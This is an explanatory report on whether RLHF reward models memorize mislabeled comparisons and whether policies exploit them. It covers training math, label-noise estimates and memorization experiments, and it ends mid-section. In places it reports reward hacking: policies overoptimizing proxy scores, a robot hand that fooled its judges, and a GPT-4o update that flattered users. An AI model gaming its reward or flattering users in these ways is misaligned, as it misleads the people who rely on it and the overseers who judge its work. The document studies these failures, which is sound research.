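# Do reward models memorize mislabeled comparisons, and do policies exploit the result?

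## Reward models, comparisons and the ways a comparison can be wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of AI assistants train language models to produce responses that score highly. They use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from these judgments. Each training example is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Large datasets contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and some of the labels are wrong.

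A wrong label could do more harm than its small share of the data suggests. Neural networks can fit even random labels by memorizing individual examples. A reward model that memorized a wrong label would give a high score to a response that people would reject, and a language model trained on its scores might learn to produce that response. To judge whether this happens, we need to know how the training works and what "wrong" can mean for a label that records an opinion.

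### Collecting comparisons and training on them

The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. People evaluate a language model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their evaluations, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. In the last step, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

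Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built an early complete version at OpenAI. Their labelers read a Reddit post and two summaries, then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better than the other. The team released 64,832 comparisons. They usually collected only one label per comparison, to get as many labeled pairs as possible.

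For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking yields six to 36 comparisons, which overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into the data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. The team then kept all comparisons from one prompt together in training.

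In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Researchers have audited the resulting public dataset, HH-RLHF, for wrong labels more often than any other.

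To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They connect scores to labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

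Training then minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the label actually recorded:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The difference inside the brackets, called the margin, is the score of the response labeled better minus the score of the other. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so widening the margin always reduces it a little further. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores. The label determines only which response's score comes first in the formula, so it affects training in the same way whether it was chosen carefully or carelessly.

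### Optimizing a policy against the scores

Developers can use a finished reward model to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in the early work, proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

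Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the policy and reference model are identical. The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

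Best-of-n is simpler and changes no parameters. One samples n responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This selection also amounts to a new policy, and its distance from the reference model has a well-known formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If all the responses the reference model could give are ranked from lowest to highest score, each response's place in the ranking can be written as a number u between 0 and 1. For one random sample, u is uniform, and for the best of n samples, its density is n·u^(n−1). The distance is the average logarithm of that density over the selected responses, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 at n = 16, 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, so even many samples move the policy only moderately.

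Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature had assumed it was exact. For example, a model with only two equally likely outputs can never move further than log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is close to exact when each response is so unlikely that n samples rarely contain duplicates, as is usual with long free-form answers.

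### Overoptimization

As a developer optimizes a policy against a fixed reward model, the policy's score keeps rising, but past some point its true quality falls. This is called overoptimization, and it is one form of reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not want). Measuring it requires many judgments of true quality, which are expensive to collect from humans.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by letting a model stand in for people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and declared its scores to be the truth. This gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimized policies against a proxy and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went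 on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and on its data. In the best-of-n case true quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers had chosen that formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

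In the experiment, the gold model always labeled the response it scored higher as preferred, so every label was correct by the experiment's standard. Overoptimization still occurred, so a policy's exploitation of a reward model is not proof that comparisons were mislabeled. Gao and colleagues name a mismatch between the labels and what people want as another source of overoptimization, and they say their design excludes it.

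Their theoretical discussion also covers a proxy score that equals the true score plus independent noise, where the true score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so true quality rises, but by less than the proxy score does. True quality declines only if the errors are of a different kind, for example if they are large and concentrated on a few responses, or if they grow as the policy moves away from familiar responses. Memorized labels can therefore explain a decline only if they produce errors of that kind.

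Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The same law fit runs in which they drew the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that the gold model's less favored response sometimes won. In their theory, such noise lowers the gain they can guarantee but does not change the shape of the law. However, this noise mostly affects pairs with similar gold scores, whereas a labeler can make a mistake on any pair.

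Bai and colleagues tested for overoptimization in reward models trained on human labels. They split their data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with both. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave clearly higher scores. Part of the policy's gain in score was therefore specific to the first half of the data. Memorized labels would produce such a gap, but so would any other accident of a finite sample, and this method would not reveal a bias present in both halves.

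Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score no longer measures what people want. The argument about mislabeled comparisons combines the two, since overfitting would cause errors in the reward model and the policy would then overoptimize against them.

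### Five things behind a suspicious label

A mislabeled comparison is one whose label contradicts the preference that the dataset's makers wanted it to record. This definition is hard to apply because labels that look wrong have different origins.

Labelers sometimes make mistakes. Casper and colleagues mention flagging attention, lack of time and pay per example, which gives labelers a reason to rush. In one HH-RLHF comparison, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeler prefers the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes this comparison as an example of an incorrect preference.

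They also give an example of a near tie, in which the user wants help with an outdoor running routine and both replies only ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. One reply must still be labeled the winner, but choosing at random would work as well. People may not even have a stable preference between such replies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed participants the response they had rejected as though they had chosen it, and they missed the swap 91% of the time.

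Annotators also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) hand-sorted samples of disagreements from two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair. Most of these disagreements came from taste or from a vague prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators split over whether a 356-word response or a 53-word one was better. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other.

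The question put to annotators can also create disagreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers for one overall verdict and got 61.65% agreement. When it asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. *Helpful or Safe?* describes the same difficulty in UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset that rates responses on four scales. A popular version reduces those ratings to one winner per prompt, and when helpfulness and safety conflict, the winner reflects a choice between those values.

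A bias that annotators share is harder to detect because they agree with each other. Casper and colleagues point out that language models trained by RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that people reward the confidence. They also describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to human judges who saw only a flat image. Lambert's main example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything a user said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its training had included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could cause this problem even if no user pressed the wrong button.

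Finally, a software bug can corrupt a label after the judgment is made. Argilla, a company that makes annotation tools, sorted the UltraFeedback responses by rating and found that some with the top score of 10 had scathing written critiques. It narrowed the fault down to about 2,000 examples. Wu, however, writes that corrected ratings give a different winner in nearly half of all examples. The two figures probably count different things. Argilla switched to another set of ratings for its own version of the data instead of repairing only the faulty scores, and that switch would reorder many pairs the bug had not affected.

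### Is a minority label an error?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels will often go to the worse response even if labelers are careful and the labeling process has no faults. If response A's true score is one point higher than response B's, a labeler picks A with probability σ(1), or 73%, and B the other 27% of the time. The chance of picking B falls to 12% at a gap of 2 and to just under 2% at a gap of 4.

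One can call the 27% of labels that favor B errors, since B has the lower true score. This is the natural reading in an experiment with a gold model, where the true scores are known. The formula suggests a different reading, in which those labels help the reward model learn the size of the gap. If 73% of a large number of labels favor A on pairs with a true gap of 1, the average loss is smallest at a margin of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which matches the true gap. Without the minority labels, the reward model could not learn that the gap is 1 and not 5. If someone changed them all to favor A, minimizing the loss would push the margin up without limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree.

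This defense of minority labels depends on averaging, but most datasets have only one label per comparison. A reward model that pools many similar pairs can still learn the right reward gap, but one that fits each pair separately learns a large margin in the wrong direction on 27% of them. Whether minority labels do harm therefore depends on whether the model memorizes, which we can't determine by counting the labels.

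In practice, reward models also fall short of the formula. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on data with several labels per pair, and one version kept every annotator's label. On new pairs, the models still gave about as large a margin when people disagreed as when they agreed.

The clear cases of labeling error are slips, processing faults and labels an experimenter flipped on purpose. In this report, a minority vote on a close or contested pair does not count as an error just because it was outvoted.

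### Isolated and systematic errors

Memorization means fitting a label only because that example was in the training data, not because of a pattern it shares with other examples. A reward model can also learn an error without memorizing it, but only if something in the text predicts the error.

Nothing in the text predicts a random labeling error. The labeler who preferred "That's a tough one" may have pressed the wrong key, and most of the next thousand comparisons about studying, or about short answers, will favor the opposite kind of response. A reward model can fit this label only by using details peculiar to the one example. Those details don't help it predict labels on new data, so a developer can in principle detect the problem by checking whether held-out loss rises while training loss falls.

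A bias that annotators share behaves differently. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, length predicts labels throughout the data, and the model learns this early and easily, as it would any true regularity. Held-out comparisons from the same annotators contain the same bias, so learning it raises the model's measured accuracy. Policies can exploit this preference, and a familiar result is that their answers grow longer and longer. This doesn't involve memorization, so there is no obvious reason a remedy for memorization would help.

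The remaining kinds fall in between. Near ties carry almost no signal, so a model can fit them exactly only by memorizing them, and it then stores a strong preference where none exists. When the model has no information about who gave each label, honest disagreement acts like random noise, unless one camp outnumbers the other on a recognizable type of question. In that case, the model learns the majority's taste. Processing faults can produce either scattered errors or errors that follow a rule. A fault that gives top marks to very bad responses follows a rule, and although most of the data contradicts that rule, a model can generalize far more easily from 2,000 such cases than from 2,000 scattered errors.

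### What agreement rates measure

No one has a list of the true errors in a human dataset, so the closest substitute is how often two judges agree on the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the contractors who supplied their training labels and 77.3% among a separate group. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of pairs for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. Agreement was lower in an early study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people chose among four responses, so guessing would give 25%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the 2019 study's researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their paid labelers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

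Converting an agreement rate into an error rate requires assumptions. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF about 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, about 37% of the workers' labels would be wrong. If both groups erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 25% of the time, because two judges who are each right with probability 0.755 agree 63% of the time. If every disagreement were a matter of taste, there would be no errors. Even two perfectly attentive people whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula would agree only 61% of the time on pairs with a gap of 1.

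In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a trained in-house group and an outside group judged the same 209 pairs of responses, and both could call a pair equally good. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In nearly all the other cases, one group saw a tie and the other did not. If both groups had been forced to pick a better response, they would have appeared to contradict each other on many of those pairs.

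Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. The higher agreement after discussion suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had missed something, although discussion also makes people conform. Their task was narrow, with a written standard for a good summary, and taste seems to matter more on open-ended requests. Zhang and colleagues found substantial disagreement on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They traced 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 to faults, such as made-up facts, that annotators had missed or weighed differently. These cases make up between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset.

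Other researchers try to estimate errors directly, but their estimates depend heavily on who or what judges the labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares the usual methods. One has a language model score both responses and counts the label as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. Another takes a vote among public reward models. A third trains reward models on the dataset itself and counts a set percentage of comparisons, those with the smallest margins, as errors, so the researcher picks the error rate in advance.

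Two studies from 2026 add estimates for HH-RLHF. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* flags suspect labels automatically across several datasets. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* describes an audit of the test split that selected unusual comparisons and sent them to an AI arbitrator. The table lists both studies' estimates with the other figures for HH-RLHF.

| Source | Who or what judged the labels | Result for HH-RLHF |
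|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's researchers | about 37% disagreement |
| Wu | 50 online participants | 43.9% disagreement |
| Wang and colleagues | ten reward models trained on the same data | average margin below zero on about 25% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | automatic flagging | 38.97% flagged |
| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* | AI arbitrator, on flagged test pairs only | 191 errors confirmed among 450 flagged, out of 8,552 |

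The estimates differ mostly because the methods differ. The 191 confirmed errors are 2% of the test split, but the arbitrator's count covers only the flagged tail, so 2% is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. The arbitrator can also be wrong. When two other AI models judged the same pairs, any two of the three models agreed on 60% to 68% of them, no better than people do. The figure from Wang and colleagues probably undercounts slips, because a reward model that has memorized a wrong label gives it a positive margin, and the count then misses it. Automatic flagging gives 3.58% for the HelpSteer dataset, 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 47.77% for SHP. The SHP figure probably reflects close and contested pairs that the method treats as errors, since taken literally it would make the labels barely better than coin flips.

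A reasonable estimate is that several percent of the labels in ordinary human data are outright mistakes, and that many more pairs are close or contested. Experiments in which researchers flip 20% or 40% of labels at random are therefore harsher than most real datasets in one respect, because they reverse clear preferences as often as doubtful ones.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about mislabeled comparisons is a chain, and each link can fail while the earlier ones hold.

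1. **Labels are wrong.** Some comparisons contradict the preference they should record, and enough of them are isolated errors that no pattern in the text explains.
2. **Reward models memorize them.** Under the training that developers actually use, the reward model ends up with a positive margin on many of these comparisons, because it has stored the examples. A model that left them at a negative margin would have ignored the errors.
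3. **The memorized errors spread to new responses.** A policy writes fresh text and almost never repeats a training response word for word. A stored error matters only if it also raises the scores of responses that the reward model has not seen.
4. **Policies exploit them.** Some of the inflated scores must be exploitable errors, which means that they sit on responses the policy can reach and are high enough to beat the scores of good answers, so that optimization moves toward them and true quality suffers.

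## Why networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that networks usually learn useful patterns first and memorize wrong labels later. This order matters for reward models because no stopping point would keep the patterns and leave out the errors if networks fitted every example at the same speed. The order results from how examples add up in the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the parameters. The same explanation applies to comparisons, but only under certain conditions.

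### Fitting labels that carry no information

Large networks can memorize random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by giving a random label to every training photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. An image network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored only 9.78% on new photographs, about the same as guessing. The same network scored 85.75% on new photographs when trained on the true labels. The result counts against an older explanation for the success of large networks, which was that their design or training procedure kept them from simply memorizing their data.

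The team repeated the test on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, even though the team had not adjusted the training settings for them. Adding weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and dropout (switching off random units during training) only lowered the figure to 91.18%. The team also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. By that measure, a reward model with billions of parameters has more than enough to store every wrong label in a preference dataset.

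When the researchers randomized only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks had learned what they could from the remaining correct labels and had also memorized the wrong ones. They began to fit the random labels only after several passes through the data, because a random label on one photograph doesn't help predict the label on the next. This matters for reward models, which developers often train for only one or a few passes.

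### Patterns come first

These experiments showed that networks can memorize, but not whether they do so when the data contain patterns they could learn instead. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy on the noisy training set and on clean validation images. Validation accuracy peaked well before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fit the rest of the training labels.

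In another experiment, the researchers trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real labels, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random labels, the error rates varied much less between examples. The easy examples in real data presumably follow simple patterns that a network finds within one pass, whatever its starting point, while random labels follow no such patterns.

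The researchers also measured how complicated the learned rule was by counting the images where a tiny change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. The count rose sharply when the network moved from fitting correct labels to fitting wrong ones.

Dropout slowed the memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. In the ImageNet experiment, a network with dropout still fitted most of the random labels. The two findings are compatible if dropout slows memorization but enough training makes up for the delay.

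### Why the gradient favors correct labels at first

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, tracked a network's predictions on mislabeled examples during training. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained ResNet-34, a standard image network. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled photographs. Later it predicted the wrong labels instead.

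The researchers proved that the same thing happens in a far simpler system. Their data points come from two clouds in a high-dimensional space, centered at v and −v. With probability Δ, a coin flip replaces a point's true label. Half of the coin flips give the correct label anyway, so Δ = 0.4 produces 20% wrong labels. A linear classifier with one parameter per dimension learns from these labels by gradient descent.

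Every example pushes the parameters along its own input, and the push is stronger the further the current prediction is from the label. At the start, the predictions are uninformative, so the pushes are nearly equal in strength. Most labels are correct, so the sum of the pushes points roughly toward v, the direction that separates the clouds. As the classifier turns that way, its predictions increasingly match the correct labels and contradict the wrong ones, so the correctly labeled examples push less and the mislabeled ones push more. The gradient then begins to point in directions perpendicular to v, which reflect only random variation in individual data points. A high-dimensional space has enough of these directions to fit every wrong label.

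In the formal result, the classifier at first identifies the true class of at most 50.01% of the mislabeled examples. By the end of the early phase, it identifies more than 99.99%. If training continues forever, it eventually matches every wrong label. Theorems on early stopping rely on the same delay between learning the true classes and fitting the wrong labels.

The proof requires the examples to form tight clouds and to have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. With 20% wrong labels, there must be more than 0.8 dimensions per example. The theory's logistic loss suits reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss is the same loss applied to the difference between two responses. However, a reward model's last layer typically works with a few thousand features, while a dataset can have hundreds of thousands of comparisons. If a developer trained only that layer, the ratio would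 be far too low, and the model could not store most scattered errors. Developers usually train all the parameters, which provides the capacity, but the theorem does not cover such networks. For these, Liu and colleagues show that a wrong label enters the gradient in the same way, and they support their other claims with experiments.

### A worked example with 20% flipped labels

Suppose one response in every comparison is clearly better, and the same feature identifies it each time, such as whether the response answers the question. Someone then flips 20% of the labels at random. Let m be the score advantage the reward model gives the truly better response because of this feature. A correctly labeled pair has a margin of m, and a flipped pair has a margin of −m.

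Raising a pair's margin slightly lowers its loss at a rate of 1 − σ(margin). This rate is the pull that the pair exerts on its own margin. A correct pair pulls m up with force 1 − σ(m), while a flipped pair pulls m down with force 1 − σ(−m), which equals σ(m). The average pull on the shared feature is therefore

0.8 × (1 − σ(m)) − 0.2 × σ(m) = 0.8 − σ(m).

| Advantage m of the better response | Pull of each correct pair | Pull of each flipped pair | Average pull on the shared feature | Average loss |
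|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | +0.18 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.07 | 0.51 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.53 |

At the start of training, every pair contributes a gradient of the same size, and the correct pairs set the direction of the update because there are more of them. The gradients cancel when the reward margin m reaches log 4, or about 1.39, where the model gives the truly better response a probability of 0.8. Raising m further would increase the average loss.

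At this point, each flipped pair still pulls with a force of 0.8 and each correct pair with 0.2. The flipped pairs are a fifth of the data but account for 64% of the remaining loss. The shared feature can't reduce this loss any further, so the model can lower it only through details specific to single examples, such as an odd phrase in one response. No other pair opposes the pull on such a detail. If these details are equally prominent in all pairs, they now raise a flipped pair's margin four times as fast as a correct pair's. The model has fitted a flipped label once the pair's details add more to its margin than the 1.39 points that the shared feature subtracts.

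The model can use such details from the beginning, but at first it learns the shared feature much faster. With 100,000 comparisons, the total pull on the shared feature starts at 0.3 × 100,000, or 30,000, compared with 0.5 for a detail found in one pair. Real responses contain many such details, which narrows the gap.

The gap also narrows when a true pattern is rare. If a feature occurs in only ten comparisons and two of them are flipped, the total pull on it starts at 3, only six times the pull on a unique detail. A reward model may therefore learn a correct preference about an obscure subject not much sooner than it memorizes an error. Methods that discard comparisons with a high loss early in training risk discarding correct comparisons about obscure subjects too.

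If most labels of some recognizable type are wrong, the model learns the wrong labels before the correct ones. Suppose only 30% of labels are correct when the worse response is longer and more polished. The average pull on these comparisons is then 0.3 − σ(m), which is −0.2 at the start. The model quickly learns to prefer the worse response and settles at a probability of 0.3 for the better one. Stopping earlier would not remove the error, as with any bias that annotators share.

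### Human errors are easier to fit than random ones

Experimenters usually create wrong labels by flipping correct ones at random, but people tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of examples. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created the CIFAR-10N dataset by paying online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training photographs, with three workers per photograph. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. They also made a harder version, with 40% of labels wrong, by choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one.

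For each version, they generated synthetic errors with the same rates of confusion between classes. For example, if workers had mislabeled a certain share of trucks as automobiles, the synthetic set contained the same share of such errors, but on randomly chosen trucks. A ResNet-34 network fitted the human errors more readily than the synthetic ones. After ordinary training, it was also less accurate on clean test photographs with the human labels than with the synthetic ones, by 4.4 percentage points with 9% errors and by 9 points with 40% errors, where test accuracy fell to 77.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the difference was only 1.2 points.

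Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to misleading images. They sorted each class's photographs into five groups by appearance and found that the human errors varied from group to group, while the synthetic errors hardly varied. A photograph's appearance therefore helps predict whether and how a worker will mislabel it.

The researchers count any confident fit to a wrong label as memorization, but some of these fits probably don't qualify in the stricter sense. A network can learn that deer photographed in a certain way are often labeled "horse" and repeat the mistake on new photographs. This would help explain why human errors lowered test accuracy more.

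The same is likely to happen with comparisons. Labelers probably miss made-up facts more often when the response is fluent and confident, so the text partly predicts the mistake. If so, learning and memorization will separate more cleanly in experiments with randomly flipped labels than in human preference data.

### When wrong labels come first

In a recent experiment, however, networks began to learn the wrong labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113, and replaced some of the training answers with random wrong ones. Over the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong answers rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with several optimizers, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

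The researchers used full-batch training, in which every update uses the entire training set. They found that the gradients from correct and wrong answers partly opposed each other, yet early updates reduced the loss on both. The loss fell more per example on the wrong answers, which were the smaller group. With small batches, each batch contains different wrong answers, and a step that helps fit one set generally doesn't help fit the next. Liu and Lu therefore expect the effect to weaken or disappear.

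The task probably also matters. Modular addition is known for grokking, in which a network fits its whole training set long before it finds the rule that works on new examples. Early in training, the network has not found a pattern that predicts the correct answers, so it has to memorize them too, and the usual reason for learning correct labels first is missing. The networks did eventually learn the rule. In networks trained with 80% wrong answers, keeping only the strongest periodic component in each neuron gave nearly perfect accuracy on new sums, although the memorized errors still reduced the accuracy of the unfiltered networks.

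The test was also run on MNIST, with 5% wrong labels, to see whether the order of learning was specific to arithmetic. After the first epoch, which is a single update in full-batch training, the network's answers matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. After the second epoch, they matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones.

This result is weak evidence for early memorization. A network that names the right digit 2.9% of the time is wrong the other 97.1%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a ninth of its errors will match them, so it will agree with the wrong labels 10.8% of the time without any memorization. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second epoch. The first update seems to have left the network worse than chance on the correct labels, which explains the apparent advantage of the wrong ones. The arithmetic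 result is the better counterexample, but it depends on a hard-to-find pattern and an unusual training method.

### Starting from a pretrained language model

The networks in these experiments began with random parameters. A reward model begins as a language model that has already learned a lot about text, which could make it more or less likely to learn correct labels before wrong ones. Its general knowledge makes useful patterns available from the first step, but its size and detailed representations of text could also make individual examples easier to memorize.

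The available evidence suggests that networks trained on text also tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, to classify questions in the TREC dataset by type. They corrupted 40% of the labels with asymmetric noise, which tends to mislabel a class as one particular other class. Early in training, the mislabeled questions had clearly higher losses than the correctly labeled ones, but the gap narrowed as BERT gradually memorized the wrong labels.

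Yuan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which BERT memorized wrong labels far more slowly than a BiLSTM, an older type of language network that had no pretraining. The two also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. BERT is much smaller than current reward models, and its task was to classify questions by type, which is easier than judging which of two long answers is better.

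An image experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a good starting point. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, trained one network on correct CIFAR-10 labels and another of the same design on labels with 50% noise, then trained each on a single new photograph of a deer labeled "cat". The network first trained on correct labels took 99 steps to learn the wrong label, while the other took two. On correctly labeled new photographs, the more accurate networks typically learned faster, so a good starting point widened the gap in learning speed between correct and wrong labels.

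The analogy to language models is loose. The wrong label contradicted the clean network on a task it had already learned, whereas pretraining on text doesn't teach a model which of two responses people prefer. Pretraining should protect best against wrong labels when the preference follows from something the model already recognizes, such as whether a reply is on topic.

### When the order should hold for reward models

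Reward models should be most likely to learn correct labels first when the wrong labels are isolated slips and the better response is easy to recognize. It helps that a comparison has only two possible labels, because whatever the model learns about the true preference directly worsens its fit to the flipped pairs. In modular addition, with 113 possible answers, correct and wrong labels compete less directly. Developers also normally train reward models on small batches, which removes one of the conditions behind the modular addition result.

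The model's ability to recognize the better response matters at least as much. Suppose two long solutions to a mathematics problem differ only in one faulty step, and the reward model can't detect the fault. Even if the labeler was careful, the label is effectively random to this model. The model can fit such labels, correct or wrong, only through incidental details, so it doesn't tend to fit the correct ones first. The same is true of near ties, where m stays close to zero. The tendency to learn correct labels first also doesn't apply to errors that follow a recognizable pattern.

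Repetition determines how far a network gets in memorizing wrong labels. Training for a single epoch limits this because each comparison contributes to only one update. The overlapping comparisons in InstructGPT weakened that protection, since one response could appear in as many as eight of them. Even without such overlap, the phase in which a network learns mostly from correct labels can be short. Zhang and colleagues' image networks took only a small constant factor longer to train on random labels than on true ones, and in Liu and Lu's experiments, wider networks memorized faster. A developer therefore can't tell from this order alone how many epochs a large reward model can train for before it starts to memorize wrong labels.

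## Whether reward models memorize wrong comparisons

To memorize wrong comparisons, a reward model needs enough capacity and enough training on each comparison. Capacity is easy to estimate, and reward models have far more than they need. It is harder to tell how much they memorize in practice, because most studies measure overfitting in general and few look at comparisons known to be wrong.

### Storage capacity

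A label that marks one of two responses as better carries at most one bit of information, so the labels of 100,000 comparisons carry at most 100,000 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits a language model can hold. They trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The better a model predicts such a string, the more of it the model must have stored. They enlarged the dataset until the models stored no more, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

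At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 28,000 parameters could hold all 100,000 labels, and reward models commonly have billions. A model that already recognizes the better response in every pair would only need to store which labels are wrong. If 5% are wrong, that takes 0.29 bits per comparison, or 29,000 bits in total. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower capacity, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for another family of small transformers trained on random labels. At that capacity, roughly 127,000 parameters would still be enough for all 100,000 labels.

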